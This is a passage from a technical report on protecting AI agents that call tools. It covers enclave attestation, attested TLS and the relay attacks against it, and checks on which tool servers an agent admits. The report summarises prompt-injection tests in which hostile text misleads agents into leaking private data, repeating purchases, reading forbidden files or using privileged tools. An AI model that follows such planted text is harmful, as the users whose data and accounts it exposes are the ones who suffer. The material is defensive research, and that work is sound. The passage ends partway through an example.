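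For later requests, Omega measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these with stored measurements of the model, the agent and the agent's policy. In tests by Bodea and colleagues, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while input and output added about 200 milliseconds. Reusing the platform, model and agent attestations therefore saves about 25 seconds per request.

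Bodea and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols, to prove that if a user accepts the report, then a genuine Omega system computed the result and a network attacker learned neither the request nor the result. The proof covers the attestation protocol but not the separation between agents. It also assumes that CPU and GPU attestation is sound, which a physical attack such as TEE.fail can undermine.

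### Speed and the missing isolation

The prototype ran on AMD processors and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Bodea and colleagues compared it with agents in containers, which share one operating system kernel, and in ordinary and confidential virtual machines. The start-up times below for containers and Omega are calculated from the ratios they report.

| Where each agent runs | Start-up time | Time to first token |
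|---|---|---|
| Container | about 0.03 s | 20.4 ms |
| Ordinary virtual machine | about 6.5 s | 22.7 ms |
| Own confidential virtual machine | 18.12 s | 31.8 ms |
| Omega | about 0.1 s | 31.3 ms |

On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, Omega took 5–20% less time per turn than separate confidential virtual machines. It was 7% slower on average than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, both of which used the GPU without its confidential mode. Omega used only 1.54 GiB more memory than containers, and less than a tenth as much as separate confidential virtual machines. Bodea and colleagues describe its performance as matching non-confidential deployments, which fits these memory results better than the speed results. Checking a tool call against the policy took about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 1.7 seconds for the model to produce the request.

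These measurements come from a prototype that lacked both the three-level isolation and the measured boot. The researchers estimated the overhead of isolation separately. Switching to another level and back took about 0.01 milliseconds, and they used the number of calls that agents made to calculate an overhead of only 0.005–0.03%. The experiments provide no evidence that the isolation would withstand an attack.

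The design also assumes that a component behaves as measured after Omega validates it, and Bodea and colleagues do not try to defend against a later compromise. Such a compromise would matter most in the model service, which processes requests from several agents together. If an attacker exploited a bug there, as happened at NEAR AI, they could read those agents' prompts even if levels 0 and 1 remained secure.

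### Attacks against the policies

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with an adapted version of MCPSecBench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. They wrote their own attacks and gave the agents three servers with simulated tools that recorded whether an attack had worked. Each attack used 20 user prompts, and the results are averages of ten runs with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B.

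| Attack | Success without a policy | Success with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private data to an attacker | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeating a purchase | 90% | 0% |
| Reading a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Using a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changing the amount of a transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses the transfer |

The zeros show that the orchestrator enforces its rules even when hostile text has completely misled the model. They are weaker evidence of how a clinic would fare, because the researchers knew each attack when they wrote the policy against it, while a clinic has to write its rules before it knows what an attacker will try.

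With hostile text in the context, GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call 71.2% of the time. This rose to 81% with the policy, because the error messages helped the model return to the task. Two smaller models also improved, by 6 and 9 percentage points. Without hostile text, GPT OSS 120B reached 99%, but the researchers did not test that case with the policy on, so the results don't show how often a policy blocks legitimate work.

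The tests left out poisoned tool descriptions and tools that impersonate others. Bodea and colleagues say attestation prevents both attacks by design. Forough and colleagues nevertheless cite Bodea and colleagues as showing that tool servers are easy to impersonate without attestation. It is also doubtful that attestation prevents these attacks by outside tools, because Omega's list of attested components includes the model, the agent code and the user's input but no tool servers.

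### Controlling what happens inside a tool

Omega examines the request to a tool but cannot observe what the tool then does. Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University address that gap in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (2026). They give the example of a tool described only as writing a file, whose code also sends the file's size to a metrics service. That may be unacceptable for a confidential project.

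The method uses a program to analyse the tool's source code and list its possible effects, such as writing files or using the network. The user's application receives this list, called a *synopsis*, when it connects to the tool server. The analysis cannot determine which file a future call will write to, so on its own it would have to reject many harmless tools. The tool's developer therefore wraps each risky operation in a small sandbox, which receives fresh limits with every call. The analysis also confirms that every such operation is wrapped and that no code can alter the limits.

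If a user is editing a confidential project, the application can let a single tool call write to the project folder and block that call's network access. Anthropic's sandbox, which the researchers used for comparison, wraps the whole tool server and applies the same rules to every call.

Adam and colleagues tested three situations with a real MCP server written in Rust, each in a harmless and a harmful version. They replayed recorded sessions with two of Anthropic's smaller models, so that every defence faced the same requests. The combined method made the right decision in all six cases. Code analysis alone got five right and wrongly blocked one legitimate file write. The fixed sandbox got three right, the same as no protection. In one situation, the agent copied a settings file into a project and then published the project. The combined method allowed this when the file was harmless, and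 kept the file private when it contained a secret key.

Six cases demonstrate the prototype but are too few to measure its reliability. The prototype assumes that someone supplies the correct policy for each call. The analysis handles only Rust, while many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, where it is harder to find every effect. It also restricts the network by domain name, so it would probably miss a hidden copy like the one in postmark-mcp.

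The method is reliable only with attestation. Without it, a server could send the synopsis of one program and run another. Adam and colleagues call for an enclave or a similar security chip to confirm that the server runs the analysed code, but their prototype does not include this. Omega can supply the missing evidence for a tool that runs as one of its agents. With the two approaches combined, the orchestrator would check the arguments and the small sandboxes would check the effects.

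### When to choose this option

Running a tool inside the enclave makes sense under the following conditions:

- The tool can finish its work with files loaded in advance, and nothing outside has to change as a result.
- Someone can review its code and libraries and rebuild them to the published measurement.
- The sandbox suits the input. A code interpreter runs programs that hostile text may have shaped, so it needs a separate kernel or privilege level more than a unit converter does.
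- Every route to files, the network and other programs passes through the sandbox.
- Any data that the tool saves is encrypted, and the enclave can detect an outdated copy.
- Users can keep up with the new reference value that each update requires.

The clinic's code interpreter meets the first condition easily, and most of the effort goes into its sandbox. The referral-letter parser should also run inside the environment, but separately from the model, because strangers write the letters it reads. The record store could move inside only if the records company handed over its software and the clinic's data. If it refuses, the assistant must connect to the company's own enclave.

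## Connecting to a remote tool server over attested TLS

The record store runs in the records company's own enclave, so the assistant can verify its code before sending a patient's identifier. An attestation report proves only that such an enclave exists somewhere. The assistant also needs proof that its encrypted connection ends inside that enclave. Research published in 2026 showed that several products did not reliably provide this proof.

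### What an ordinary certificate proves

When the assistant connects to the record store over ordinary TLS, the server presents a certificate in which a certification authority confirms that a public key belongs to a domain name. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues explain in *Separate but Together* that the authority issues the certificate once the applicant has shown control of the name. Mihalcea points out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (2026) that a server can still present a valid certificate after an attacker has taken it over. The records company could also move the store to an ordinary server, and every client that checked only the certificate would still connect.

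The certificate is still worth checking, because a report identifies code but not the company that runs it. Anyone with a copy of the record store's software could run it in a rented enclave and get a report with the same measurement. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that ordinary applications check both the certificate and the report. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises TLS. Internet-Drafts can change at any time and expire after six months.

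### An attested connection step by step

Attested TLS builds on how TLS 1.3 sets up encryption. In a *Diffie–Hellman key exchange*, each side generates a temporary key pair and sends the public half to the other. Both then compute the same secret, which someone who only listens cannot compute. Neither side can tell from the exchange alone whom it shares the secret with, so the server also signs the messages with a separate key.

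*TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes the original design of Cocos AI, a platform for running AI workloads in enclaves. The steps below follow that design, with the assistant's enclave as the client and the record store as the attester.

1. The assistant generates a *nonce*, a random number for one-time use, 64 bytes long. It sends the nonce in its opening message, ClientHello, with its half of the key exchange.
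2. The record store's enclave generates a new signing key pair and keeps the private key in its own memory.
3. The enclave hashes the public key together with the nonce: report data = SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce). The result is 64 bytes long and exactly fills the report's free field.
4. The chip signs an attestation report that contains this hash and the enclave's measurement.
5. The enclave replies with its half of the key exchange, in a message called ServerHello. It then sends a certificate that contains the new public key and the report, and signs the handshake with the private key.
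6. The assistant checks the handshake signature against the public key in the certificate. It also checks that the report's signature leads back to AMD or Intel.
7. The assistant recomputes the hash from the key it received and the nonce it sent. A match shows that the enclave requested the report for this key after the nonce arrived.
8. The assistant compares the measurement, firmware version and debug setting with the reference values and policy that the vendor has chosen for this server.
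9. If every check passes, the assistant completes the handshake and sends its first data, such as the access token and a patient's identifier.

Miladinovic and colleagues acknowledge two weak points in their implementation. They put the nonce in a TLS field meant for the server's host name, and proxies that inspect that field could misinterpret it. They also disabled the programming library's certificate check, because it would have rejected the enclave's self-signed certificate. A bug in their replacement code could therefore leave a connection completely unverified.

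### When both ends attest

The records company may want the same proof about the assistant, because otherwise someone who stole the clinic's access token could use it from any computer.

With mutual attestation, the record store also requests a report from the assistant in its reply. The assistant's enclave generates the report and sends it with its own certificate, and the store accepts no requests until it has checked both. Weinhold and colleagues' TLS+RA protocol carries this exchange in the existing handshake messages.

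Sheffer and colleagues note that the server still has to send its evidence before the client has proved anything, so any stranger who connects can read details of the server's software. To limit this exposure, the server can present an outside verifier's signed result, which leaves out some of those details.

In Cocos AI's mutual mode, the server checks the client's key against a list of registered participants. This identifies the client but does not verify the code it runs, so "mutual" does not always mean that both sides attest.

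### Before, during or after the handshake

Cocos AI's original design produces the report during the handshake. Other designs produce it earlier, for a certificate that many connections may use, or later, once the encrypted connection is open. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) compares the three timings. The table combines that comparison with points from Sheffer and colleagues.

| | Before | During | After |
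|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, April 2026 | Replay and diversion | Diversion and relay | None |
| Changes to TLS | None | Extensive | None |
| Changes to certificate issuing | Yes | None | None |
| Who holds data back until the check passes | TLS software | TLS software | The application, or a layer just below it |
| How to check again | Issue a new certificate | Open a new connection | Ask again on the same connection |

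Post-handshake attestation has no known attacks. This is encouraging but limited evidence that it is secure, because its formal analysis was still under way in March 2026. Sardar also co-authored the main post-handshake proposal.

With post-handshake attestation, the client can use the connection before it has seen a report. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the first application data would flow before attestation finishes. In the clinic, the host would therefore have to hold back the access token and every patient identifier until the check passed. Sheffer and colleagues prefer to attest during the handshake partly because security then doesn't depend on application code, which they consider less reliable than widely shared TLS software.

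Repeated checks are easier when attestation happens after the TLS handshake rather than during it. Mihalcea describes an AI agent that keeps a connection open and has to give fresh evidence before a high-impact action such as a payment. TLS lets a server ask a client to authenticate again on an open connection, but Sheffer and colleagues point out that a client can't ask the same of a server. An assistant is the client when it connects to a tool server, so if it relies on handshake attestation, it has to reconnect for each new check.

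Weinhold and colleagues found that generating a report took about 6 milliseconds on an AMD SEV-SNP machine in Amazon's cloud. With a simulated network delay of 80 milliseconds in each direction, typical between continents, attestation during the handshake made connecting about 5% slower than ordinary TLS. Their version of post-handshake attestation needed twice as many round trips and more than doubled the connection time once the network delay reached 10 milliseconds. Attestation adds this extra time once per connection, and one connection can carry many tool calls, so the slowdown matters more if the assistant reconnects for every call.

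### Replay, diversion and relay

In a *replay attack*, the attacker presents a report that a genuine enclave produced earlier. A nonce prevents this, because an old report cannot contain a number that the client has just generated. Private Processing, Meta's system for running WhatsApp's AI features in enclaves, lacked a nonce when the security company Trail of Bits audited it. According to *What we learned about TEE security*, a digest of the audit, an attacker who had stolen session keys could have used them as a permanent backdoor. Meta responded by adding the random number from the client's TLS greeting to the report.

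In a *diversion attack*, the attacker redirects the connection to a different machine whose reports the attacker can forge. According to the IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker needs to control the network and have the attestation key of any one machine in the world. The TEE.fail attack yields such a key. The forged report has the right measurement and a genuine Intel or AMD signature, so a client that checks only the report accepts it.

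In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura proved that diversion works against several designs. According to slides from a 2026 FOSDEM talk, it works because the designs use no certificate from a public authority and the measurement does not cover the host name. Checking an ordinary certificate as well fixes the first problem. A client can also accept only reports from particular chips, and Cocos AI's policy file has a field for the chip's identity. The client then needs a trustworthy list of the company's chips, and the IETF discussions have not yet settled how to get one.

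A *relay attack* uses a fresh report from the right enclave. Suppose an attacker sits on the network between the assistant and the record store:

1. The assistant sends its greeting and nonce, and the attacker's machine receives them.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine record store and passes on the nonce.
3. The record store's enclave returns a valid report containing the hash of its public key and the nonce.
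4. The attacker forwards the certificate and report to the assistant, but substitutes its own half of the key exchange.
5. The attacker signs this handshake with the enclave's private key, which it has stolen.
6. All the assistant's checks pass, and it sends the patient's identifier to the attacker's machine.

The attacker needs the theft in step 5 only because the report contains the enclave's public key. If the report contained just the nonce, the attacker could sign with any key that the client would otherwise accept. A client that also checked the ordinary certificate would reject a stranger, but not a cloud company that held the certificate's private key. Weinhold and colleagues warn that in such an arrangement the client depends on the cloud company for the validity of the attestation.

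### The formal analysis

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) used ProVerif to examine relay attacks. ProVerif takes a precise description of a protocol and either finds an attack or proves that none exists within the model. It assumes the cryptography is unbreakable and looks for flaws in the message exchange. The security conference ESORICS accepted the paper for 2026.

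The researchers modelled TLS 1.3 with Diffie–Hellman key exchange and a server that attests to a client. They gave the attacker the ability to obtain the server's private signing key after the server had generated it. They started from a version of the protocol in which they had already fixed diversion, so any attack that remained would be a relay. The property they tested was:

for all ev, x, y: ClientX(ev, x) ∧ ServerX(ev, y) → x = y

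Here `ev` is the evidence (the attestation report). If a client accepts `ev` on a connection with secret `x`, and a server produced `ev` on a connection with secret `y`, then `x` and `y` must be the same. In a relay attack they differ, because the attacker has one connection to the client and another to the enclave.

The researchers defined three binding levels, depending on which secret `x` and `y` stand for:

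- **Level 1** uses the shared secret from the key exchange.
- **Level 2** uses the client's handshake key, which TLS derives from that secret and both greetings.
- **Level 3** uses the client's application key, which TLS derives from everything up to the end of the server's part of the handshake. This key encrypts the data that the client sends.

A protocol that reaches one level also satisfies those below it.

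They then tested seven values that a server could put in the report's free field. The entry for Meta's earlier design comes from Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet. The entries for the other users come from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a September 2026 Internet-Draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues.

| Value in the report | Used by |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier design |
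| Separate attestation nonce | No product listed |
| Early exporter | No product listed |
| Server's public key | No product listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

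None of the seven prevented relay attacks. Miladinovic and colleagues accept that Cocos AI's method does not even reach level 1, because nothing in the report depends on the key exchange. The early exporter, a value that TLS can compute from the client's opening message, does not help. Sheffer and colleagues explain that it contains no secret unless the two sides already shared a key, and that the server contributes nothing to it.

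To fix this, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet propose adding a cryptographic value that links the evidence to the connection and changing CertificateVerify, the message in which the server signs the handshake. Together, these changes reach level 2. They think attestation during the handshake cannot reach level 3 on its own. The report travels in the server's certificate message, so it cannot include a value that depends on messages the server has not sent yet.

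### What the attacker needs

The public vulnerability record for the flaw, CVE-2026-33697, lists only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware. According to the text reproduced in VulDB's *CVE-2026-33697 in cocos*, the attacker must hold the temporary TLS private key used for attestation, and "possession of that key is sufficient to relay or divert the attested TLS session". The attacker must also intercept the connection.

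The record rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, this score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality and integrity, but an attacker would need local access and the ability to carry out a complex attack. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) shows that the record listed no known exploitation when it appeared in March.

Cocos AI made the key harder to steal by generating a new one for every connection. The attacker has to extract it during the handshake, since the assistant will not accept the same nonce later. An attacker has far more time to extract a key that a product keeps for months.

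An attacker can get the key without breaking into the enclave's memory. Someone outside the enclave may have supplied it, or a bug in the server's code may leak it. In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues add another possibility, that the key was generated from weak random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, and software that relied on those values might generate a key that an attacker could guess. Nobody has shown that this broke an attested TLS product. But the chip copies the free field into the report without interpreting it, so a valid report does not prove that the key was random or that only the enclave has it.

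An attacker who can read the whole enclave doesn't need a relay, because the patient records are in the same memory. A relay helps an attacker most when the key leaks and the rest of the enclave stays secure. Attestation should still protect the data in that case, but with these designs it does not.

Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for hardware attacks and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weak for physical attacks such as TEE.fail, which has no CVE score but lets an attacker forge reports no matter how the handshake is designed.

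### Can attestation during the handshake be made safe?

Sheffer and colleagues disagree that the report has to contain a secret. In version 06 of their draft, from August 2026, the enclave puts the following value in the report:

base = HKDF-Expand-Label(0, "attestation base", Hash(ClientHello…ServerHello), Hash.length)

binder = HKDF-Expand-Label(base, "attestation", Hash(server's public key), Hash.length)

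HKDF-Expand-Label, which TLS normally uses to derive keys, works here as a hash. The TLS hello messages contain fresh random numbers and both halves of the key exchange. Neither side can determine all of these values alone, so each connection gets a different binder. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that this method resists relay attacks as well as a secret from the finished connection would.

Sardar and colleagues reply that the binder contains no shared secret and so doesn't stop relays. They cite the TLS+RA paper, in which Weinhold and colleagues include the Diffie–Hellman secret in the hash and argue that hashing only public messages would leave a relay possible. Four of the five people who wrote the disputed draft (Sheffer, Mihalcea, Deshpande and Fossati) also co-wrote the TLS+RA paper.

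If the attacker in the relay described above substitutes its own half of the key exchange, the assistant and the enclave hash different ServerHellos, and the new binders do not match. If the attacker leaves the enclave's half in place, the binders match, but the attacker cannot compute the encryption keys. Stealing the signing key does not help in either case. On this reasoning, Sheffer and colleagues are right as long as the enclave runs the TLS software and hashes its own messages.

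The draft also allows TLS to run outside the enclave. It acknowledges that a compromised host could then run the handshake itself and ask the enclave to sign whatever binder the host needed. To prevent this, the draft has the enclave check that the binder contains a public key whose private key the enclave holds. That check does not protect the client if the host has stolen the private key. Adding the shared secret would not obviously help, because a host that runs the handshake also knows the secret.

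The seven methods in the ProVerif study do not include this binder, and Sheffer and colleagues say their design still needs formal validation. Until it has that validation, a vendor has little reason to build a new tool connection on the draft.

### Fixes and the state of the standard

Cocos AI changed its design in version 0.9.0. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe how the client now completes an ordinary TLS 1.3 handshake before it asks for a report. The enclave puts this value in the free field:

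report data = Hash(public key ‖ exporter(label, nonce))

An *exporter* is a TLS function that gives both ends of a connection the same value, derived from their shared secret. A relay uses two connections with different secrets, so the value in the enclave's report doesn't match the one the assistant computes. The assistant therefore rejects the report, even if the attacker has the private key.

The company had originally argued that its older versions still offered real protection, because a relay attacker had to both break the enclave's memory isolation and intercept the network. That fairly described the CVE's precondition, but in August Cocos AI published two further advisories, both rated 9.1. One covers a failure to tie evidence to the right session on Intel TDX. The other covers a flaw that could let the client accept AMD reports with an empty or missing free field, which defeats any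 binding method.

The responses of the other affected organisations, as the September draft lists them, varied:

- The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its test implementation in July, and the authors of the IETF draft behind it withdrew that draft a day later.
- Privasys, which makes software for enclaves, published seven advisories in early September and moved its Rust and Go TLS libraries to post-handshake attestation.
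- Edgeless Systems acknowledged relay attacks on Contrast in a July advisory rated 7.4. The draft still classed Contrast as vulnerable in September.
- Meta changed its specification to include the server's public key and a separate nonce. The draft still classes this as vulnerable, but a relay now requires a stolen key, which the earlier design did not.

The draft's count of critical advisories needs some care, because changing the timing of attestation would not fix the most severe one. That advisory, rated between 9.0 and 10.0, concerns a serious flaw in how Contrast decides which code to accept. Contrast's automatically generated policies did not detect every substituted software image.

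Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the problem lies in how products combined TLS with attestation, and that the hardware and the reports worked as designed. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software and has an interest in that conclusion, but the Cocos AI fix, which changed the protocol and kept the same chips, supports it.

By the summer of 2026, the IETF had not decided whether attestation should happen during or after the TLS handshake. Its SEAT working group discussed competing proposals in March. According to the minutes, IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, only 7 of the 26 people who answered had read the latest draft on attestation during the handshake. The chairs planned to agree on use cases first and then judge each proposal against them. Ritz's *SEAT Architecture* (2026), a draft from July, covers both timings and ways to combine them. Sardar and colleagues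 object to combining them, arguing that post-handshake attestation is sufficient and that attesting twice adds complexity.

A connection that attests after the handshake and uses an exporter is safer for the clinic. It resists relay attacks even if the signing key leaks, works with existing TLS software and allows repeat checks without reconnecting. The host has to enforce the waiting period, but its code is inside the assistant's enclave, where a reviewer can inspect it.

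### Checklist for a tool connection

A reviewer can check the following in the client's source code and by testing it against a deliberately faulty server:

- **Key binding.** The report covers the server's public key and an exporter value or shared secret from this connection. The client rejects a report whose free field is empty, missing or different from what it computed.
- **Freshness.** The client generates a new nonce for every check. If it accepts a signed result from an outside verifier instead, that result has a short lifetime, because a server can reuse it for many connections until it expires.
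- **Debug mode.** The report shows that hardware debugging is off, and the measured configuration rules out any developer mode that bypasses the enclave.
- **Termination inside the enclave.** The enclave generates the private key and runs the TLS software itself. No load balancer or front end holds the key or decrypts the traffic.
- **Identity.** The client also checks an ordinary certificate for the expected domain, and the chip's identity if the tool provider publishes a reliable list.
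- **Refusal on failure.** The client closes the connection if any check fails or the server offers no report, and never falls back to ordinary TLS. It sends no credentials, tool arguments or patient data before the last check passes.

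## Deciding which tool server to accept and checking it again at each call

Attested TLS connects the assistant to an enclave with a known measurement, but it doesn't determine which servers the assistant should connect to. If the clinic's doctors want mail and calendar tools as well as the record store, the vendor has to choose the servers, decide which of their tools the model may call, and notice if a server changes after the vendor has accepted it.

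### Three kinds of evidence called attestation

Writers on MCP use the word "attestation" for three kinds of evidence that prove different things.

| Evidence | Who vouches | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement about a server | A publisher whose key the host trusts | A server that no trusted publisher has approved | Which code the server runs |
| Capability certificate | A certificate authority | A server using MCP features it has no permission for | Which code the server runs, and how it uses the permitted features |
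| Hardware attestation report | The chip and its maker | Code other than the code the verifier expects | Who operates the server, and whether the code is safe |

In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) point out that a signature on code identifies who published the exact bytes but does not show what those bytes do. Their demonstration tool had a valid signature and read scanned documents correctly, but it also kept data from earlier calls and hid it in later requests to a permitted destination. A signed statement about a remote server proves less, because the host never receives the server's code and cannot check it against the statement.

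Agentpedia's *Attestable MCP* describes a community-built tool server that runs in an enclave and lets a client use a hardware report to check the server's code before connecting. The report does not identify the operator, so the vendor still has to decide separately whether to accept the company running the server.

### Attested Tool-Server Admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a way to record and enforce the decision whether to accept a company's tool server. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes an AI agent and wanted to connect it to Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. A typical host offers the model every tool that a server lists, so a hostile email could lead the model to call a tool that deletes the whole mailbox. Metere's design adds two checks to the host and leaves MCP's messages unchanged.

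The first check uses a *clearance assertion*, a short signed document that the server publishes at a fixed web address. It gives the server's identity, publisher and version, and the most sensitive level of data the server may handle. For health care, the levels from least to most sensitive are PUBLIC, INTERNAL, PHI (protected health information), SENSITIVE-PHI and RESEARCH-EMBARGOED.

The host holds a *trust root*, a list of public keys with the levels that each key's owner may approve. In Enclawed's strict edition, the software locks this list at startup and refuses later changes. Before the host admits a server, it checks that:

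1. the document is well formed and describes an MCP server;
2. it carries a signature and names the signing key;
3. the key is in the trust root and has not expired;
4. the trust root lets that key approve the stated level;
5. the signature is valid;
6. the level is at least as high as the host requires;
7. the server's host name is on the document's list of permitted hosts, if it has one.

Metere added the last check after testing exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied documents to hosts. The list of hosts is still optional. Without it, another server can present a copy of the document, and the host has to rely on TLS to tell the two servers apart.

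The second check is an allow-list of tools for each server. Enclawed's entry for Gmail includes tools that list labels, search threads and create drafts. If the model asks for `delete_everything`, the host refuses before it sends anything, even if Google's server offers such a tool. (Whether the clinic can verify the list from outside depends on whether the measured configuration includes it.)

If a check fails, the strict edition refuses the connection. The open edition reports the failure as a warning, and the host may explicitly choose to continue. Both editions write the decision to a hash-chained log.

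Google's servers, which prompted the design, do not publish a clearance assertion, so Enclawed skips the first check for them and relies on its own signed registration of each server. The list of tools that Enclawed wrote protects Gmail users. This is still useful, and it needs no cooperation from Google. The clearance check will matter only if publishers adopt the format, so Metere wants it in the MCP standard.

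All 48 of Metere's automated tests passed. A language model also generated 27,025 different tool names intended to get past the allow-list and 14,378 forged assertions, and the host refused them all. These larger tests add little to the smaller ones because the host accepts only exact matches and the model had no signing key, so the model's inventiveness did not affect the result. In a live test, the host sent a permitted call to Google's Gmail server and blocked a forbidden one.

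Attested Tool-Server Admission does not measure the server's code. The version number in the assertion is the publisher's claim, and the server can run different code. The assertion also has no expiry date of its own, and Metere leaves revocation to future work. A mistaken approval can therefore last until the signing key expires or the operator removes it from the trust root. The host repeats the clearance check before each tool call, but the same assertion will pass whether or not the server's code has changed.

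### AttestMCP

Maloyan and Namiot proposed the protocol extension AttestMCP in January 2026 alongside their attack tests. It uses certificates that list what a server may do. Platform vendors such as Anthropic or Cursor would run the certificate authorities. A company would prove control of its domain, and an open-source developer would prove control of a package registry account.

Each message also carries a timestamp, a nonce and an authentication code, so the host can reject altered or repeated messages. A host in permissive mode accepts servers without certificates and shows a warning. In prompt mode it asks the user, and in strict mode it refuses them. If a server has presented valid credentials before but doesn't present them in a later connection, the host warns the user.

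The certificates are coarse. The published example grants "resources" and "tools" as whole categories. Such a certificate could stop a server from using MCP's sampling feature, but unlike Metere's allow-list, it could not distinguish a tool that reads a patient's record from one that deletes it.

Maloyan and Namiot repeated their attacks with AttestMCP in place:

| Attack | Success with MCP alone | Success with AttestMCP |
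|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a file or record | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Misuse of sampling | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the host had stored the certificate.

The certificates probably account for only part of this improvement. AttestMCP also restricts data flow between servers and labels sampling requests with their origin. Maloyan and Namiot did not test the certificates alone, and they credit these two other measures with the largest reductions.

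The figure for attacks between servers matches the earlier result for blocking all flows between servers, not the 31.7% for AttestMCP's default of asking the user. The overall rate of 12.4% therefore seems to describe a stricter setting than the default.

A server with a valid certificate can still return hostile content. Maloyan and Namiot did not test attacks aimed at AttestMCP itself. The MCP specification of 28 July deprecated sampling, although the feature will keep working for at least a year (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The same release removed the opening exchange in which servers declared their capabilities, so AttestMCP would probably need some redesign.

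### What can change between connecting and calling

The result of a host's check can become wrong before the tool runs. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that many defences for AI agents assume that nothing changes between tool calls.

Tool servers change often. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address. In 4.2% of cases the server had moved to a different host under the same name, and MCP did not notify installed clients. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry also does not record tool definitions, so it cannot show when a tool itself changed. *MCPEvol-Bench*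 (2026) tracked tools and found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original ones by the latest versions.

Fixing the version number does not guarantee that a tool will keep behaving the same way. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test requests to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed although the version stayed the same. Repeated test requests can reveal such changes without special hardware, but they miss a tool that answers correctly while copying the data elsewhere.

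An attested TLS connection that ends inside the enclave closes much of this gap. If the records company replaces the enclave with another machine, the new machine does not have the connection's keys. The assistant has to reconnect, and it checks the new machine before sending anything. Some changes can still affect an open connection:

- The enclave may pass requests to other machines behind it, which the assistant has not checked.
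- The vendor may withdraw a reference value because someone has found a flaw in that version, while an old connection to it stays open.
- During an update, the vendor may accept both the old and the new measurement, and a call written for one version may reach the other.

Since MCP's July release, any request can go to any copy of a server, so clients are more likely to encounter mixed versions. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how this can cause harm. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server both accept a request that gives only a name for a new repository, but version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. A model given the 1.4 description can correctly leave out the privacy setting, and if the request then reaches a copy running 1.3, the server will publish the user's code. Both versions are genuine, so both could pass attestation.

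Kim and Kang's method records which version the model saw when it wrote the call. The host sends the call to that version, or to one successor it had already approved for that call. In a test with six waiting calls, this completed the three that stayed private and blocked the three that would have become public. Accepting only the original version blocked all six. The method needs a reviewed analysis of each server's source code, which few operators will have. As a simpler precaution, the clinic can fetch the tool descriptions again whenever the record store's measurement changes, and discard any call the model wrote from the old ones.

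Hosts can also compare tool definitions directly, but comparing only descriptions misses other changes. *SchemaCaps* (2026) tested a server that kept a file-reading tool's name and description but removed a restriction and added a parameter for an outside web address. Version 0.4.2 of the scanner mcp-scan gave no warning, because it compared only descriptions. In the study's data, asking for approval after every definition change would have produced 2,004 requests, 807 of them for changes only to descriptions or titles. Skipping those 807 would save effort, but a poisoned description can do harm by itself, so a service that handles patient data should review them too.

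The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no agreed way yet to treat a change made after approval. The charter of its Security Interest Group leaves open whether such a change is a new version, a reason to ask for approval again or a security incident.

### ACLE-MCP

*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) moves the decisive check to just before the tool runs. It starts from OAuth, the standard for giving a program limited access to a service through a token. A valid token shows that the assistant may use the record store, but gives no evidence about the software that will handle the next call. ACLE-MCP adds a *lease*, a short-lived permission tied to one caller, one checked piece of server software, one operation and a set of permitted parameters.

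The condition for running a call is:

Allow(E) ⇒ OAuthOK ∧ FreshWorkload(wid, s, τ, ρ) ∧ WithinBounds(E, I)

Here `E` is the call as the server is about to run it, and `I` is the set of limits the host gave the call. The software that will run the call, which Ding and colleagues call the workload, has the identity `wid` and the checked state `s`. The evidence dates from time `τ`, and `ρ` is the minimum standard the host demands. Under this rule, a call may run only if the caller has valid access, the software about to run it has passed a strict enough and recent enough check, and the call stays within its limits.

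Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to add a note to one patient's record:

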